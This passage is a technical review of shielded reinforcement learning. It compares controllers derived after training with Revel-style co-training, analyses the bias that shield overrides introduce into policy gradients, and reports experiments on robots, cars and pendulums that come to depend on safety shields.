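The proof applies only to this program. The network may behave differently in states where the search never compared the two, so Zhu and colleagues run them together, using the same switching rule as Revel. To apply this rule, the monitor only has to check that at least one of the polynomials is at most 0 at the predicted next state.

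### What the experiments showed

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 15 simulated control problems with 2 to 18 state variables. Most of the networks had two hidden layers of 240 and 200 units, and the largest had three layers with 1,200 units in total. Training a network took 15 to 20 minutes on a desktop computer, and finding the program and its proof took between 41 seconds and 20 minutes. They then ran each controller 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps per run.

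In seven of the problems, the network never broke the safety rule and the shield never intervened. In the other eight, the network failed between 8 and 371 times without a shield, and the shield prevented all of these failures. The following table shows a selection. The last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to reach a steady state, so lower numbers are better.

| Problem | Search for the program | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
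|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 68 s | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Quadcopter | 67 s | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 1,107 s | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 998 s | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 185 s | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 1,217 s | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Filtered oscillator | 618 s | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

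The program alone was slower than the shielded network in all 15 problems. The median difference was 36%, and in the self-driving task the program took three and a half times as long. This is good evidence for keeping the network, but it does not show how much the shield slows the network down, because the published comparison leaves out the network's speed without a shield.

The shield rarely intervened. Even in the filtered oscillator, it overrode the network in about 1.9% of the 5 million steps. For the pendulum, 65 interventions prevented 60 failures. In the platoon, it took 1,080 interventions to prevent 40 failures, and Zhu and colleagues found that every intervention was correct. After a correction, the network's next action was also unsafe, and this continued until the cars reached a state that the network could handle. In the oscillator, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe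 decision. Zhu and colleagues attribute the rest to the large penalty for unsafe states, which had made the program behave less like the network.

A polynomial of higher degree can describe a larger invariant, which leaves the network free to act in more states, but it takes more computation to find and evaluate. In separate tests on the self-driving task, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by only 4% and raised the extra running time from 7% to 27%. For the platoon, the verifier found no invariant of degree 8 within two hours. A polynomial of degree 4 in the platoon's 16 variables has up to 4,845 coefficients, and one of degree 8 has up to 735,471.

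Zhu and colleagues also tried learning the program directly by trial and error, without a network. The task was to keep a pendulum upright using only weak pushes. Two learning methods failed to find a safe linear rule despite much tuning, but the search quickly found one when it used a trained network as the oracle. So the network can help to produce the program even when the task requires only a simple one.

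### Advantages of waiting

Deriving the program after training doesn't change how the network is trained. Engineers can use any learning algorithm, or a network somebody else has trained, as long as they have a model of the system for the proof. They run the verifier only until they have one program that covers the starting states, while co-training has to find a new program and invariant after every round. They also don't need a safe program to start with, whereas Revel does, and Anderson and colleagues wrote its first programs by hand.

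The separation also helps when the system changes. Zhu and colleagues trained networks and then altered the systems they controlled, for example by lengthening the pole or adding an obstacle to the road. Without a shield, the networks failed between 3 and 203 times on the altered systems. Finding a new shield took 4 to 10 minutes, while training the networks had taken at least 25 minutes. The engineers still have to know how the system has changed, because the proof requires the new equations.

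### No protection during training

The main disadvantage of writing the program after training is that no shield exists until training is over. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted how often a standard learning algorithm, PPO, broke the safety rules while it trained without a shield. The counts for their six basic problems ranged from 3 for an oscillator to 864,467 for a drone in changing wind. They instead built the shield before training, using linear controllers from standard control theory, and training with that shield caused no violations.

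These violations do no damage if all the training takes place in a simulator. A simulator is often available, because a proof requires a model of the system and engineers can usually simulate what they can model. But a model that is good enough for a proof may not be good enough for training. In car following, the worst-case model only has to give the limits of the lead car's acceleration, while a network meant to follow closely has to learn how drivers usually behave within those limits.

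The first disadvantage therefore does not matter if the simulator is realistic enough that the network needs no further training on the real machine. If it does need more training there, engineers can derive the shield after the simulated training and leave it running, since the safety proof does not depend on the network's weights. But the shield is then fixed, and it may block improvements that the network learns later.

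A network that trains without a shield also has no chance to learn to work with one. This may partly explain why the platoon network kept proposing unsafe actions after each correction.

### Networks that no simple program can imitate

A simulator does not help with the second disadvantage. Ordinary training rewards performance, so the network may learn a behaviour that no program in the template can reproduce. Researchers call this the representation gap (*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, 2025).

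Xiong and Jagannathan, who had worked on the 2019 system, demonstrated the problem with a pendulum. They trained one network only to keep the pendulum within safe angles, and another to do the same while keeping it moving. They derived 50 linear controllers from each network and checked them with the 2019 verifier. It proved 35 of the controllers from the first network safe, and none from the second.

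A plausible reason is that, in a linear model of a pendulum, a linear rule makes the swings either die out or grow, except at an exact balance between the two. A network can keep the swings going by pushing outwards near the middle and pulling back near the limits, but a single linear rule can't do both. The experiment covers one system and one kind of rule, and a template with more branches might have done better. A failed proof also doesn't show that a controller is unsafe. Still, the task was very simple, and adding one ordinary goal reduced the success rate from 70% to zero.

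The 2019 tool also had trouble with larger systems. In Xiong and Jagannathan's tests, it found no verified controller within an hour for 13 of 20 problems, many of which combined several copies of a basic system.

If the search finds a program that behaves quite differently from the network, the proof that the program keeps the machine safe is still valid. But the invariant may then exclude the states in which the network performs best, so the shield keeps overriding the network. The network cannot adapt because it has already finished training.

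Co-training limits the gap between the network and the program while the network is still learning. PROPEL, which Revel builds on, keeps the network from drifting too far from what the program can express. Revel adds the safety proofs, and its network starts each round by imitating the latest program. Co-training may exclude some behaviours that perform well but that no program can copy.

Anderson and colleagues did not compare Revel with a program derived after training, so their results don't show how much co-training improves performance over this simpler method. If a good simulator is available and the task rewards the same behaviour that safety requires, the simpler method makes more sense to try first.

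## How are the network and the program trained together?

Revel trains the network and the program in rounds. Each round starts with a program g and an invariant φ that proves g safe, then goes through three steps, which Anderson and colleagues call lift, update and project.

1. Lift: train a network f to imitate g, and join f, g and φ into a combined controller h. At this point h behaves much like g.
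2. Update: let h control the machine and improve f by policy gradient, leaving g and φ unchanged.
3. Project: among the programs that the verifier can prove safe, look for the one that behaves most like h, and find an invariant for it.

The next round starts with the new program and its invariant. At the end of training, Revel returns the combined controller.

Training lasted 100,000 steps in most of the ten test tasks. With five program updates, the network trained for close to 20,000 steps at a time while the shield stayed the same.

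### Why each step is safe

The safety of a combined controller depends only on g, φ and the monitor, whatever f does.

To lift the program into a network, Revel starts with random weights and trains them to imitate the program, using DAgger or a similar method. Anderson points out that lifting is safe even if the network turns out to be a poor copy of the program. DAgger puts the half-trained copy in control during training, so on a real machine that copy would also have to run behind the monitor.

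Updating changes only the weights of f, so the old proof still applies. In the speed-limit example, the network can learn by trial that accelerating at 6 from a standstill, which the monitor allows, brings the car up to speed sooner than accelerating at 3, as the program does.

Projection is the only step that changes g and φ, so it is the only one that needs a verifier. The old pair can stay in use until the new pair is verified. The search starts with the old program as its best candidate and returns it if it finds nothing closer to h.

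The new proof covers runs that begin in a starting state, so the natural time to switch programs is between episodes. Suppose the new program in the speed example aimed for a lower speed, and its invariant included speeds only up to 0.62. A car travelling at 0.9 when the programs are switched would be outside that invariant, so the new proof would not cover it.

### Mirror descent over policies

The three steps come from PROPEL (Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning), which Verma and colleagues published in 2019. It was designed to find short programs that perform well, with no safety requirement. Verma (2021) explains in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* why such programs are hard to find directly. A program with if-tests often has no usable policy gradient, because a small change to a test may have no effect or may make the program take a different branch. Searching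 through programs by trial and error often fails to reach even basic performance. Copying a good controller is much easier, because the controller can supply the right action for each state the program gets wrong.

PROPEL therefore treats the programs as a small set G inside a larger set H of policies that also contain a network. It improves the policy in H, where gradients are available, and then returns to G. In mathematical terms, a round goes from the program gₜ to the program gₜ₊₁ in two moves:

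hₜ = gₜ − η∇J(gₜ),

gₜ₊₁ = the program g in G with the smallest D(g, hₜ).

J is the expected total cost, η is the step size, and D measures how different two policies are. We can subtract one policy from another because their actions in each state are numbers.

This is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods for minimising a function under a constraint. Mirror descent allows any D from a class called Bregman divergences. To construct one, you choose a strictly convex function R and measure how far R at one point lies above its tangent at another:

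D(x, y) = R(x) − R(y) − R′(y)(x − y).

With R(x) = x², this equals (x − y)², the ordinary squared distance. A different R can give the same change more weight in one part of the space than in another. In the implementation, D is an imitation loss, which measures how far the program's actions are from those of the controller it copies.

Unlike textbook mirror descent, both systems take the gradient with respect to the network alone instead of over all of H, and their projections find only an approximately closest program. Anderson and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss of performance under simplifying assumptions, including that J is convex. In practice, each round also contains many gradient steps because each step is small and noisy.

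Revel differs from PROPEL as follows.

| | PROPEL | Revel |
|---|---|---|
| Action of the combined policy | Program's action plus a weighted network action | Network's action if it passes the check, otherwise the program's |
| Network at the start of a round | Random weights | Copy of the program |
| Programs allowed in the projection | Any program in the chosen language | Only programs with a safety proof |
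| Final result | The program alone | The combined controller |

PROPEL adds the network's output to the program's action, which offers no protection because the network can add a dangerous amount to a harmless action. Verma tested PROPEL on simulated car racing and reported crashes among the results. One program it found controls the accelerator with a single if-test and reads 2 of the car's 29 sensors, the position on the track and the engine speed. If the car is close to the middle of the track, the program uses one standard engine-speed controller, and otherwise a second one with a slightly different setting.

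### Splitting the program into regions

Revel's projection has to search among programs that are simple enough to verify but flexible enough to copy something of what the network has learned. Anderson and colleagues chose piecewise linear programs, which have the form

if χ₁(s) then g₁(s), else if χ₂(s) then g₂(s), and so on.

Each test χᵢ compares a weighted sum of the state variables with a number, or combines several such comparisons. Each gᵢ is a linear rule with a constant term, such as a = 5(0.6 − v) = 3 − 5v.

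A single linear rule is often too crude to match the network. Suppose a network has learned to approach a speed of 0.8 without accelerating at more than 2, perhaps because accelerating harder uses too much energy. When its speed v is below 0.4, it applies an acceleration of a = 2, and above that it applies a = 5(0.8 − v). A single linear rule can match either formula but not both, since the second would give an acceleration of 4 from a standstill. A program with two regions, each with its own linear rule, can match the network exactly.

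Revel searches for such divisions by trial and error. It picks a region by a heuristic and splits it in two with a random plane, which is a threshold such as v = 0.4 when there is one state variable and a line when there are two. It then fits a new safe linear rule in each half and keeps the resulting program if it is closer to the combined controller than the best one so far. A cut at v = 0.1 would improve the copy less than one at v = 0.4, and Revel may miss the best cut because it makes a fixed number of attempts.

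Anderson and colleagues describe this in their text as successive refinement of the program. In their pseudocode, however, every attempt splits the program that entered the projection, and only the best attempt is kept. Under the pseudocode, a program gains at most one region per round, so five rounds could turn one rule into at most six.

A program with several regions also needs an invariant that covers all of them together. In the two-region example, the rule a = 2 would eventually break any speed limit if it applied at every speed. It is safe because the other rule applies above 0.4. The first rule takes speeds between 0 and 0.4 to speeds between 0.19 and 0.61, and the second takes speeds between 0.4 and 0.82 to speeds between 0.59 and 0.82. All of these lie between 0 and 0.82, so that range is an invariant of the whole program. Revel similarly combines the invariants of the parts into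 one for the whole program.

### Imitation that stays among the safe programs

Within one region, a linear rule is a short list of numbers, and fitting them to recorded actions is an ordinary learning problem. Revel can calculate how each number affects the imitation loss and adjust the numbers to reduce that loss. However, a rule that closely copies a good network may have no safety proof.

Revel verifies the rule during fitting, because a rule fitted first and verified afterwards would be useless if the proof failed. Its safe imitation procedure repeats the following steps.

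1. Draw a box around the current rule, giving each of its numbers a lower and an upper bound. Make the box large enough to contain every rule that one gradient step could reach.
2. Search the box for unsafe rules. Whenever one turns up, trim the box to exclude it. Continue until abstract interpretation proves that every rule left in the box is safe.
3. Take a gradient step that brings the rule closer to the controller it should imitate.
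4. If the step has left the box, move to the nearest point in the box.

The last step takes very little computation, because the nearest point in a box can be found one number at a time. Each number outside its bounds is set to the nearer bound, and the others stay the same.

The speed example shows how one calculation can prove infinitely many programs safe. Take all the programs a = 5(c − v) with c between 0.5 and 0.7. They give

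v′ = 0.5v + 0.5c + e,

where the disturbance e lies between −0.01 and 0.01. If v is between 0 and 0.72, the lowest possible next speed is 0 + 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. The highest is 0.36 + 0.35 + 0.01 = 0.72. The range from 0 to 0.72 is therefore an invariant of every program in the box, and the speed limit is 1, so all of them are safe.

Now suppose the network proposes a = 5(1.2 − v). An exact copy would have c = 1.2 and break the speed limit. The table shows what safe imitation does instead if each gradient step can change c by up to 0.1 and the search trims only as much as necessary.

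| Step | c before | Box for c | Highest speed in the box | Box after trimming | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.72 | unchanged | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.82 | unchanged | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.92 | unchanged | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.88 to 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.98 |

The rule is unconstrained until the fourth step, when the box reaches the speed limit. After that, the gradient would still increase c, but the box keeps it at 0.98. At that value, the program imitates the unsafe network as closely as a safe program of this form can.

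Every intermediate rule is safe as well. This matters because Revel gathers its training data with DAgger, which puts the copy in control.

### Why a thin strip of programs is enough

In this example, we can compute the complete set of safe values for c and keep it for the whole search. When a rule has more than one number to choose, the safe combinations rarely form a box.

The strength of the correction can also vary, so that the program is a = k(c − v) with k between 0 and 10. The highest speed the program can reach from a standstill is then c + 0.1/k, which is c + 0.02 when k = 5, as before. A weak correction needs a larger margin, so c can be at most 0.9 when k = 1 but can be as high as 0.99 when k = 10. A single box that contains both of these values of k cannot extend above c = 0.9, because it also contains the program with the weakest correction and the highest target. It therefore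 excludes some of the best safe programs.

Many small boxes could cover the safe set more accurately, but their number grows quickly. A linear rule for a machine with four state variables and two actions has ten numbers. Dividing the range of each into ten parts gives ten billion boxes, and the verifier would have to check every one.

A gradient search passes through very few of those boxes. If it takes 50 steps, Revel needs 50 boxes, one around each point on the path, and the verifier can ignore every program outside them. Anderson explains that this does not restrict the search at a given step if the box for that step contains every possible next step.

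This saving comes with a restriction, because the search can only pass through programs that the verifier can prove safe. In one of Revel's tasks, an unsafe area lies between a robot's starting point and its goal. The layout is symmetrical, so passing on either side is equally good. If the first program goes round on the left, the search can't gradually turn it into one that goes round on the right, because the programs in between would drive into the unsafe area and the boxes exclude them. This does no harm here, but if the route on the right were much shorter, the search could remain stuck with the longer one.

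### How fast the invariant grows

A better program can make exploring the machine safer only if the program's invariant includes new states. How quickly the invariant gains new states depends on which actions the program imitates.

Suppose the program sets the car's acceleration to a = 5(c − v), where v is the car's speed and c is its target speed. A verifier that computes the speeds the car can reach from a standstill finds that they stay between 0 and c + 0.02. If the speed limit is 1, co-training can therefore raise c from 0.6 to at most 0.98.

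Suppose higher speeds earn more reward, and the program learns from the actions that the combined controller executes. With c = 0.6, the network can aim for at most 0.61. The best network for holding that speed is a = 10(0.61 − v), which corrects any deviation in a single step. While the car is cruising, its average speed is 0.61 and its average acceleration is 0. The program that fits these data best has c = 0.61. (The hard acceleration from a standstill pulls the estimate up a little, but in a run of 100 steps it adds less than 0.01.)

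The new program has an invariant from 0 to 0.63, so in the next round the network can aim for 0.62, and so on:

| Completed projections | c | Top of the invariant | Highest speed the network can aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 38 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With five projections, as in the Revel experiments, the car would gain only 0.05.

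This slow progress has a general cause. The combined controller never leaves φ, so a program that copied it perfectly would never leave φ either. If the verifier followed such a program forward without losing precision, it would find no new states. In the example, the invariant grows only because the copy is imperfect. The network cancels a disturbance in one step, but the program removes only half of it per step, so the speed varies over a slightly wider range under the program.

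Suppose instead that the program learns from all the network's proposals, including those the monitor rejects. If the network proposes a = 5(0.98 − v) at every speed, the program can copy this in one round. The new invariant runs from 0 to 1, and the network can then target 0.99. The proposals do not have to be safe. If the network targeted 1.2, safe imitation would stop at c = 0.98.

A new program trained on the executed actions would learn almost nothing from that network, because almost all of those actions would be the old program's own choices. The monitor accepts the network's proposals only up to a speed of 0.24. Starting from a standstill, the car exceeds this speed after one step, and the old program is in control from then on.

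It is unclear whether Revel imitates the combined controller or the network alone. Anderson and colleagues write that it imitates the combined controller, but in their pseudocode they pass only the network to the safe imitation procedure. Anderson's later account of the algorithm has the same discrepancy.

The pseudocode also includes a test that can block large steps. After fitting the new rules to the network, the algorithm accepts the resulting program only if it is closer to the combined controller than the best candidate so far. In a run of 100 actions with the network that aims for 0.98, the combined controller takes the first action from the network and the other 99 from the old program. The old program therefore matches 99 of the actions and the new program matches one, so the test rejects the new program even though it is safe and much faster. Taken literally, neither version would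 produce the large step in this example.

The difference matters most when the best behaviour lies just outside the invariant, as it does here. If the network instead improves by finding a smoother route or better timing among already permitted states, the executed actions contain all of that improvement. Large steps may also be rare because the network learns from its rewards. At a speed of 0.6, a proposal to go much faster leads only to the program's cautious action, while a proposal to hold 0.61 succeeds, so the network will tend towards 0.61 and may never propose 0.98.

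### Starting the network afresh

Each round of Revel's pseudocode begins by lifting the current program. The lift step takes the program and its invariant as input, but not the previous round's network. If the implementation follows the pseudocode, Revel discards the old network and trains a new one to imitate the program. PROPEL also starts each round with a new network.

Starting afresh each round follows from the mirror descent view, in which the programs should improve from round to round and the network is a means of taking the next step from the current program. Starting afresh also limits the representation gap, which could otherwise widen over the rounds.

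The disadvantage is that the new network has to relearn whatever the program could not express. In the speed example, the old network may have learned to accelerate at 6 from a standstill. The program a = 5(0.61 − v) accelerates at only about 3 there, so the next network begins with that lower acceleration and has to learn the higher one again. Revel keeps only the network from the final update, which it returns as part of the combined controller.

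An engineer could keep the old network and pair it with the new program and invariant, instead of starting with a new network, and the combined controller would be just as safe. But the mirror descent analysis would no longer describe the algorithm, because the step would start from a different policy than the analysis assumes.

### Where the first program comes from

Anderson and colleagues wrote the first program for each task by hand. It only has to be proved safe, not to perform well. For the car, even a = 5(0.1 − v) would do, with an invariant from 0 to 0.12. But the first program determines where the search begins and which states the network can explore in the first round. If the invariant grows slowly, a very conservative first program may still restrict the network at the end of training.

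When nobody has written a suitable program, engineers can often calculate one. Xiong and Jagannathan calculate their linear controllers from the known equations of motion with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control engineering. It finds the linear rule that minimises a weighted sum of the squared distance from a target state and the squared action. For the car without disturbances, if the weighted sum at each step is (v − c)² + 0.02a², the rule with the lowest total over all steps is exactly a = 5(c − v).

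This calculation doesn't account for unsafe states. It gives the same rule for a target of 0.99, even though gusts could then push the car to 1.01. So the verifier still has to check the result, and the engineer may have to choose a more cautious target. For a machine with nonlinear equations, the method also needs a linear approximation, which may be accurate only near the target.

PROPEL can also start without an initial program, by projecting a trained network to obtain one. Verma tried this with racing networks trained by DDPG. This would solve only part of the problem for Revel, because safe imitation needs a safe rule to draw its first box around. An engineer with a simulator could instead use counterexample-guided search to derive a verified program from the trained network, and then improve it by co-training.

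## Does the shield distort what the network learns?

Revel's network trains while the shield is running, so some of the actions it proposes are never carried out. When the monitor rejects a proposal, the program chooses the action instead. The observed result then comes from the program's action, and the effect of the network's own action remains unknown. This loses information and can also push the network in the wrong direction.

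### The missing part of the gradient

For the combined controller h, the policy gradient formula is

∇J(h) = E[X], where X = ∇ log h(a | s) · Q(s, a).

Let Z be 1 at a step where the network acts and 0 at a step where the program acts. When Z = 1, h picks its action with the network's probabilities, so the step shows how to adjust the network's weights. When Z = 0, Anderson and colleagues treat the action as independent of the weights, so the step contributes nothing. Training the network alone therefore follows E[ZX] instead of E[X]. The difference is the bias:

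E[X] − E[ZX] = E[(1 − Z)X].

Only the overridden steps contribute to the bias, but a low intervention rate does not guarantee that it is small, because X can be large at those steps. Suppose X is a single number that averages 1 over the 98% of steps where the network acts and −60 over the other 2%. The full gradient is then 0.98 − 1.2 = −0.22, while the network's share is 0.98, so the network moves the wrong way. This is plausible because the monitor intervenes near the edge of the invariant, where a small change in the action can change the cost a lot.

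### Revel's regret bound

Anderson and colleagues bound this bias and insert the result into a general theorem about mirror descent from the work on PROPEL. They obtain a bound on the regret, which is how much worse the learned programs are on average than the best possible one:

E[(J(g₁) + … + J(g_T)) / T] − J(g*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lz).

The symbols have the following meanings.

- T is the number of rounds, g₁ to g_T are the programs that the rounds produce, and g* is the best safe program of the permitted form.
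- σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the gradient estimates.
- ε limits the projection error, the distance between the program that the search finds and the closest safe program.
- β limits the bias that comes from estimating the network's gradient from samples.
- L limits how fast the gradient of J changes from one policy to another.
- z is an upper limit on the intervention rate.
- O(…) means "at most a constant times".

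The first term shrinks with more rounds and a more accurate projection, but Lz stays the same no matter how long training lasts. The theorem therefore predicts that a network learns better when the shield overrides it less often.

The bound is weak for training runs as short as those in the experiments. With five rounds and a perfect projection, √(1/T) is still about 0.45. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a hundred rounds, each with its own search for a verified program.

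### Where the proof falls short

The theorem assumes that the cost J is convex in the policy, meaning that the average of two policies never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. This does not generally hold in deep reinforcement learning. In one of Revel's own test tasks, an unsafe area lies between the robot and its goal, and passing it on the left is as good as passing it on the right. The average of those two policies has a higher cost than either, because it heads straight for the unsafe area and the shield has to stop it.

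The analysis also assumes that the policies form a vector space and that the distance between any two of them has an upper limit. Taken literally, these assumptions contradict each other, because in a vector space you can multiply a policy by any number, so distances have no limit. Restricting the analysis to a bounded convex set of policies would fix this, but not the problem with J.

Another limitation of the theorem is that it bounds the average cost of all the programs, including the early ones, whereas Revel returns the last combined controller, whose cost does not appear in the formula. That controller could be much better than its program or, like the network that holds the car at a crawl, much worse. The bound is also relative to the best program. Engineers add a network because they expect it to do better than any program they could verify, and the theorem doesn't establish whether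 it will.

The proof contains a gap as well. It splits the network's gradient into two parts:

E[ZX] = E[Z] · E[X] + Cov(Z, X).

The covariance measures whether X tends to be different at the steps where the network acts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each of its components is at most √(Var(Z) · Var(Xᵢ)), where Xᵢ is the matching component of X. Anderson and colleagues bound Var(Z) by 1, which leaves a constant c√B, where B limits the variance of each component and c converts the component bounds into a bound on the whole vector. In the last line they state the total bias as O(β + Lz), without c√B, but they cannot drop that constant because it does not depend on z. Anderson repeats the step in his dissertation.

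The gap is easy to close because Z takes only the values 0 and 1. If the shield intervenes at a rate r, the variance of Z is r(1 − r), which is at most z, so the covariance term is at most c√(Bz). This bound again goes to zero with the intervention rate, but slowly. Cutting interventions from 25% to 1% of steps lowers it only by a factor of five, from 0.5c√B to 0.1c√B.

A more direct argument gives a better bound. The bias is E[(1 − Z)X], and the proof already includes an argument that X has some maximum size M. The bias therefore cannot exceed Mz, which is 0.01M at the lower rate and 0.25M at the higher one. So the bias does fall in proportion to the intervention rate, as the theorem states, but the constant should be M instead of L.

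The theorem takes z as given, so it does not show that z is small in practice. In the speed-limit example, if the network targets 0.98 while the program targets 0.6, the shield rejects 99 of the network's first 100 proposals, and a bound with z = 0.99 is useless. Revel reduces this risk by starting each round with a network that imitates the program, so most of its early proposals should pass the check.

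### Recording an overridden step

The proof assumes that the network's weights have no influence on an overridden step. For a network that always proposes the same action in a given state, this is correct unless the proposal is at the very edge of what the monitor accepts, because the monitor would still reject a slightly different bad proposal. But many networks sample their actions at random, so their weights also determine how often the monitor rejects a proposal.

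Suppose the car is travelling at 0.6, where the monitor accepts accelerations of up to 0.1. The network proposes 0.5 with probability p and 0.1 otherwise. An acceleration of 0.1 leads to a long-run cost of 10. If the network proposes 0.5, the program sets a = 0 instead, which leads to a cost of 12. The expected cost is

10(1 − p) + 12p = 10 + 2p,

so its gradient with respect to p is 2, and the network should lower p.

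If the learner drops the overridden steps, the remaining data contain only accelerations of 0.1, each with a penalty of 10. The policy gradient formula then gives −10, so training raises p. Most algorithms avoid this wrong sign by subtracting the average penalty before each update. The result is then 2p, which has the right sign but is far too small when refusals are rare. At p = 0.01, it is a hundredth of the correct value.

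If the learner credits the refused action, it records that proposing 0.5 led to a cost of 12. Adding this 12 to the −10 gives exactly 2. The cost belongs to the proposed action, even though the car never carried it out, because proposing 0.5 caused the program to step in. For the network, the shield is part of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* gives the general rule for shields that correct an action, which is that the gradient estimate has no bias if it combines the value of the executed action with the probability of the proposed one.

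The learner can also credit the program's action, recording that a = 0 led to a cost of 12. This record is accurate, but it would teach the network to propose 0 less often without singling out the proposal of 0.5 that caused the problem. Crediting the program's action makes more sense for algorithms with a critic, a second network that estimates Q(s, a). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action, since otherwise it assigns outcomes to actions that the machine never took. But such a critic has no data about refused actions, so its estimates for them are guesses, and a network that proposes the action with the best estimate may propose a refused one.

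Training the critic on the refused action avoids the guessing but is subject to action aliasing. Refused proposals that lead to the same executed action have the same value, so a perfect critic is flat across them. With a correcting shield, the critic is flat only in some directions, because different proposals can have different nearest safe actions. With Revel's rule, every refused proposal in a given state leads to the same action, so the critic is flat in all directions.

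### Penalties for being overridden

A penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions gives the flat region a slope, but it also changes the network's objective. Suppose in the speed example that the program's action leads to a cost of 8 instead of 12. The expected cost is now 10 − 2p, so the best network always proposes 0.5, so that the program's action is always executed. If the learner adds a penalty of 3 for each override, the total becomes 10 + p. The network then learns to propose 0.1, which never triggers the shield but has an expected cost of 10 instead of 8.

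*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* compared such methods on four simulated tasks: a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a robot finding a short path around obstacles. For A2C, an algorithm that samples its actions, a penalty improved results clearly on the pendulum and the quadrotor and slightly on the energy system, but made them slightly worse on the navigation task. This fits the example, because the shortest path runs close to the obstacles and a penalty discourages the network from steering the robot there. The main comparison shows only the best of four penalty weights, which favours the penalty. On the pendulum, a weight that was too large could greatly reduce performance.

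The same experiments included TD3, an algorithm that uses a critic and always proposes the same action in a given state. In one version, TD3 treated the shield as part of the environment and credited the refused action. In the other, it credited the corrected action and computed how the correction depends on the network's proposal. Without penalties, the first version was clearly better on three of the four tasks, and the two were about equal on the pendulum. Some training runs of the second version failed to converge. Adding penalty terms fixed this and made the second version perform as well as the first or better, but the second version needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The flat critic did less damage than the theory suggests, probably because a real critic's errors give it some slope.

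Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (*Safety Filtering While Training*, 2024) also studied changes to training with a shield, in simulation and on a small drone. They found that a network performs better if it can learn to account for the shield than if engineers add the shield only after training. This supports training the two together, whichever record the learner keeps.

Recent systems still differ on whether to record the action the network proposed or the one that was executed. *FAITH* (2026) credits the proposed action and adds no safety term to the reward, so that safety and performance do not compete. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stores the proposed action for the network, but reduces the reward by the distance between the proposed and executed actions. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026)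 trains the critic on the executed action and penalises the network separately for unsafe proposals.

There is a theoretical argument for leaving the penalty out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner that treats the shield as part of the environment can still reach the best safe performance if the shield is permissive enough. This condition matters for Revel because its monitor allows only what one program's invariant covers. If the best behaviour lies outside that invariant, the network cannot carry it out, however the refusals are recorded. Its refused proposals can only show where a larger invariant would help, and a penalty trains it to stop making them.

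### Networks that rely on the shield

A network trained behind a shield may learn little about danger, because the shield prevents the consequences of unsafe actions. Testing the network without the shield shows how much it relies on it.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, did this with simulated robots that had to cross an arena without hitting each other or any obstacles. During training, a shield corrected every unsafe action. They then removed the shield and ran 300 test episodes for each method. The first two columns of results come from the training setting, with three robots and four obstacles. The last column comes from a test with 16 robots and two obstacles, a setting the networks had not trained in.

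| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Robots reaching their goal, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SAC with distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| IQL with distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the failure of SAC, a standard algorithm with a critic, to the shield's corrections, which hid the consequences of unsafe proposals and led the critic to overvalue them. IQL learns only from executed actions and did far better with three robots, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the choice of which actions to record may not explain the whole gap.

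With 16 robots, even IQL had a collision in every episode. Its training data contained almost no near-collisions, because the shield had prevented them, so the network never learned to get out of one. Changing how the learner records a step cannot fix this, since the steps it needs are missing. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar effect on shields that learn from data, where an overcautious shield can block the exploration that would show it is overcautious.

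Distillation trains the network on near-collisions without causing any. A computer generates states in which robots are about to collide, calculates what the shield would do in each, and trains the network to copy it. The cleanest comparison in the table is between SAC with and without distillation. Distillation reduced collisions from 98.3% of episodes to none, but about 5% of the robots no longer reached their goals. The lack of collisions in 300 episodes also doesn't prove that they can't happen, since the true rate could still be around 1%.

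Penalties worked much less well here. Gadipudi and colleagues also trained SAC with a penalty for interventions and a reward term that discouraged robots from approaching anything they could hit. With three robots and four obstacles, collisions fell to 44.0% of episodes, but only 11.4% of the robots reached their goals, because every route through the crowded arena passes close to an obstacle or another robot.

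An earlier experiment in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supports the same conclusion. Agents learned a two-player snake game with or without a shield. After 270,000 training episodes, all of them did about equally well with the shield on. With the shield off, the best agent was the one that had trained without a shield and learned from its own collisions. Some of the others had received a reward of −100 for every blocked action, but they still did worse.

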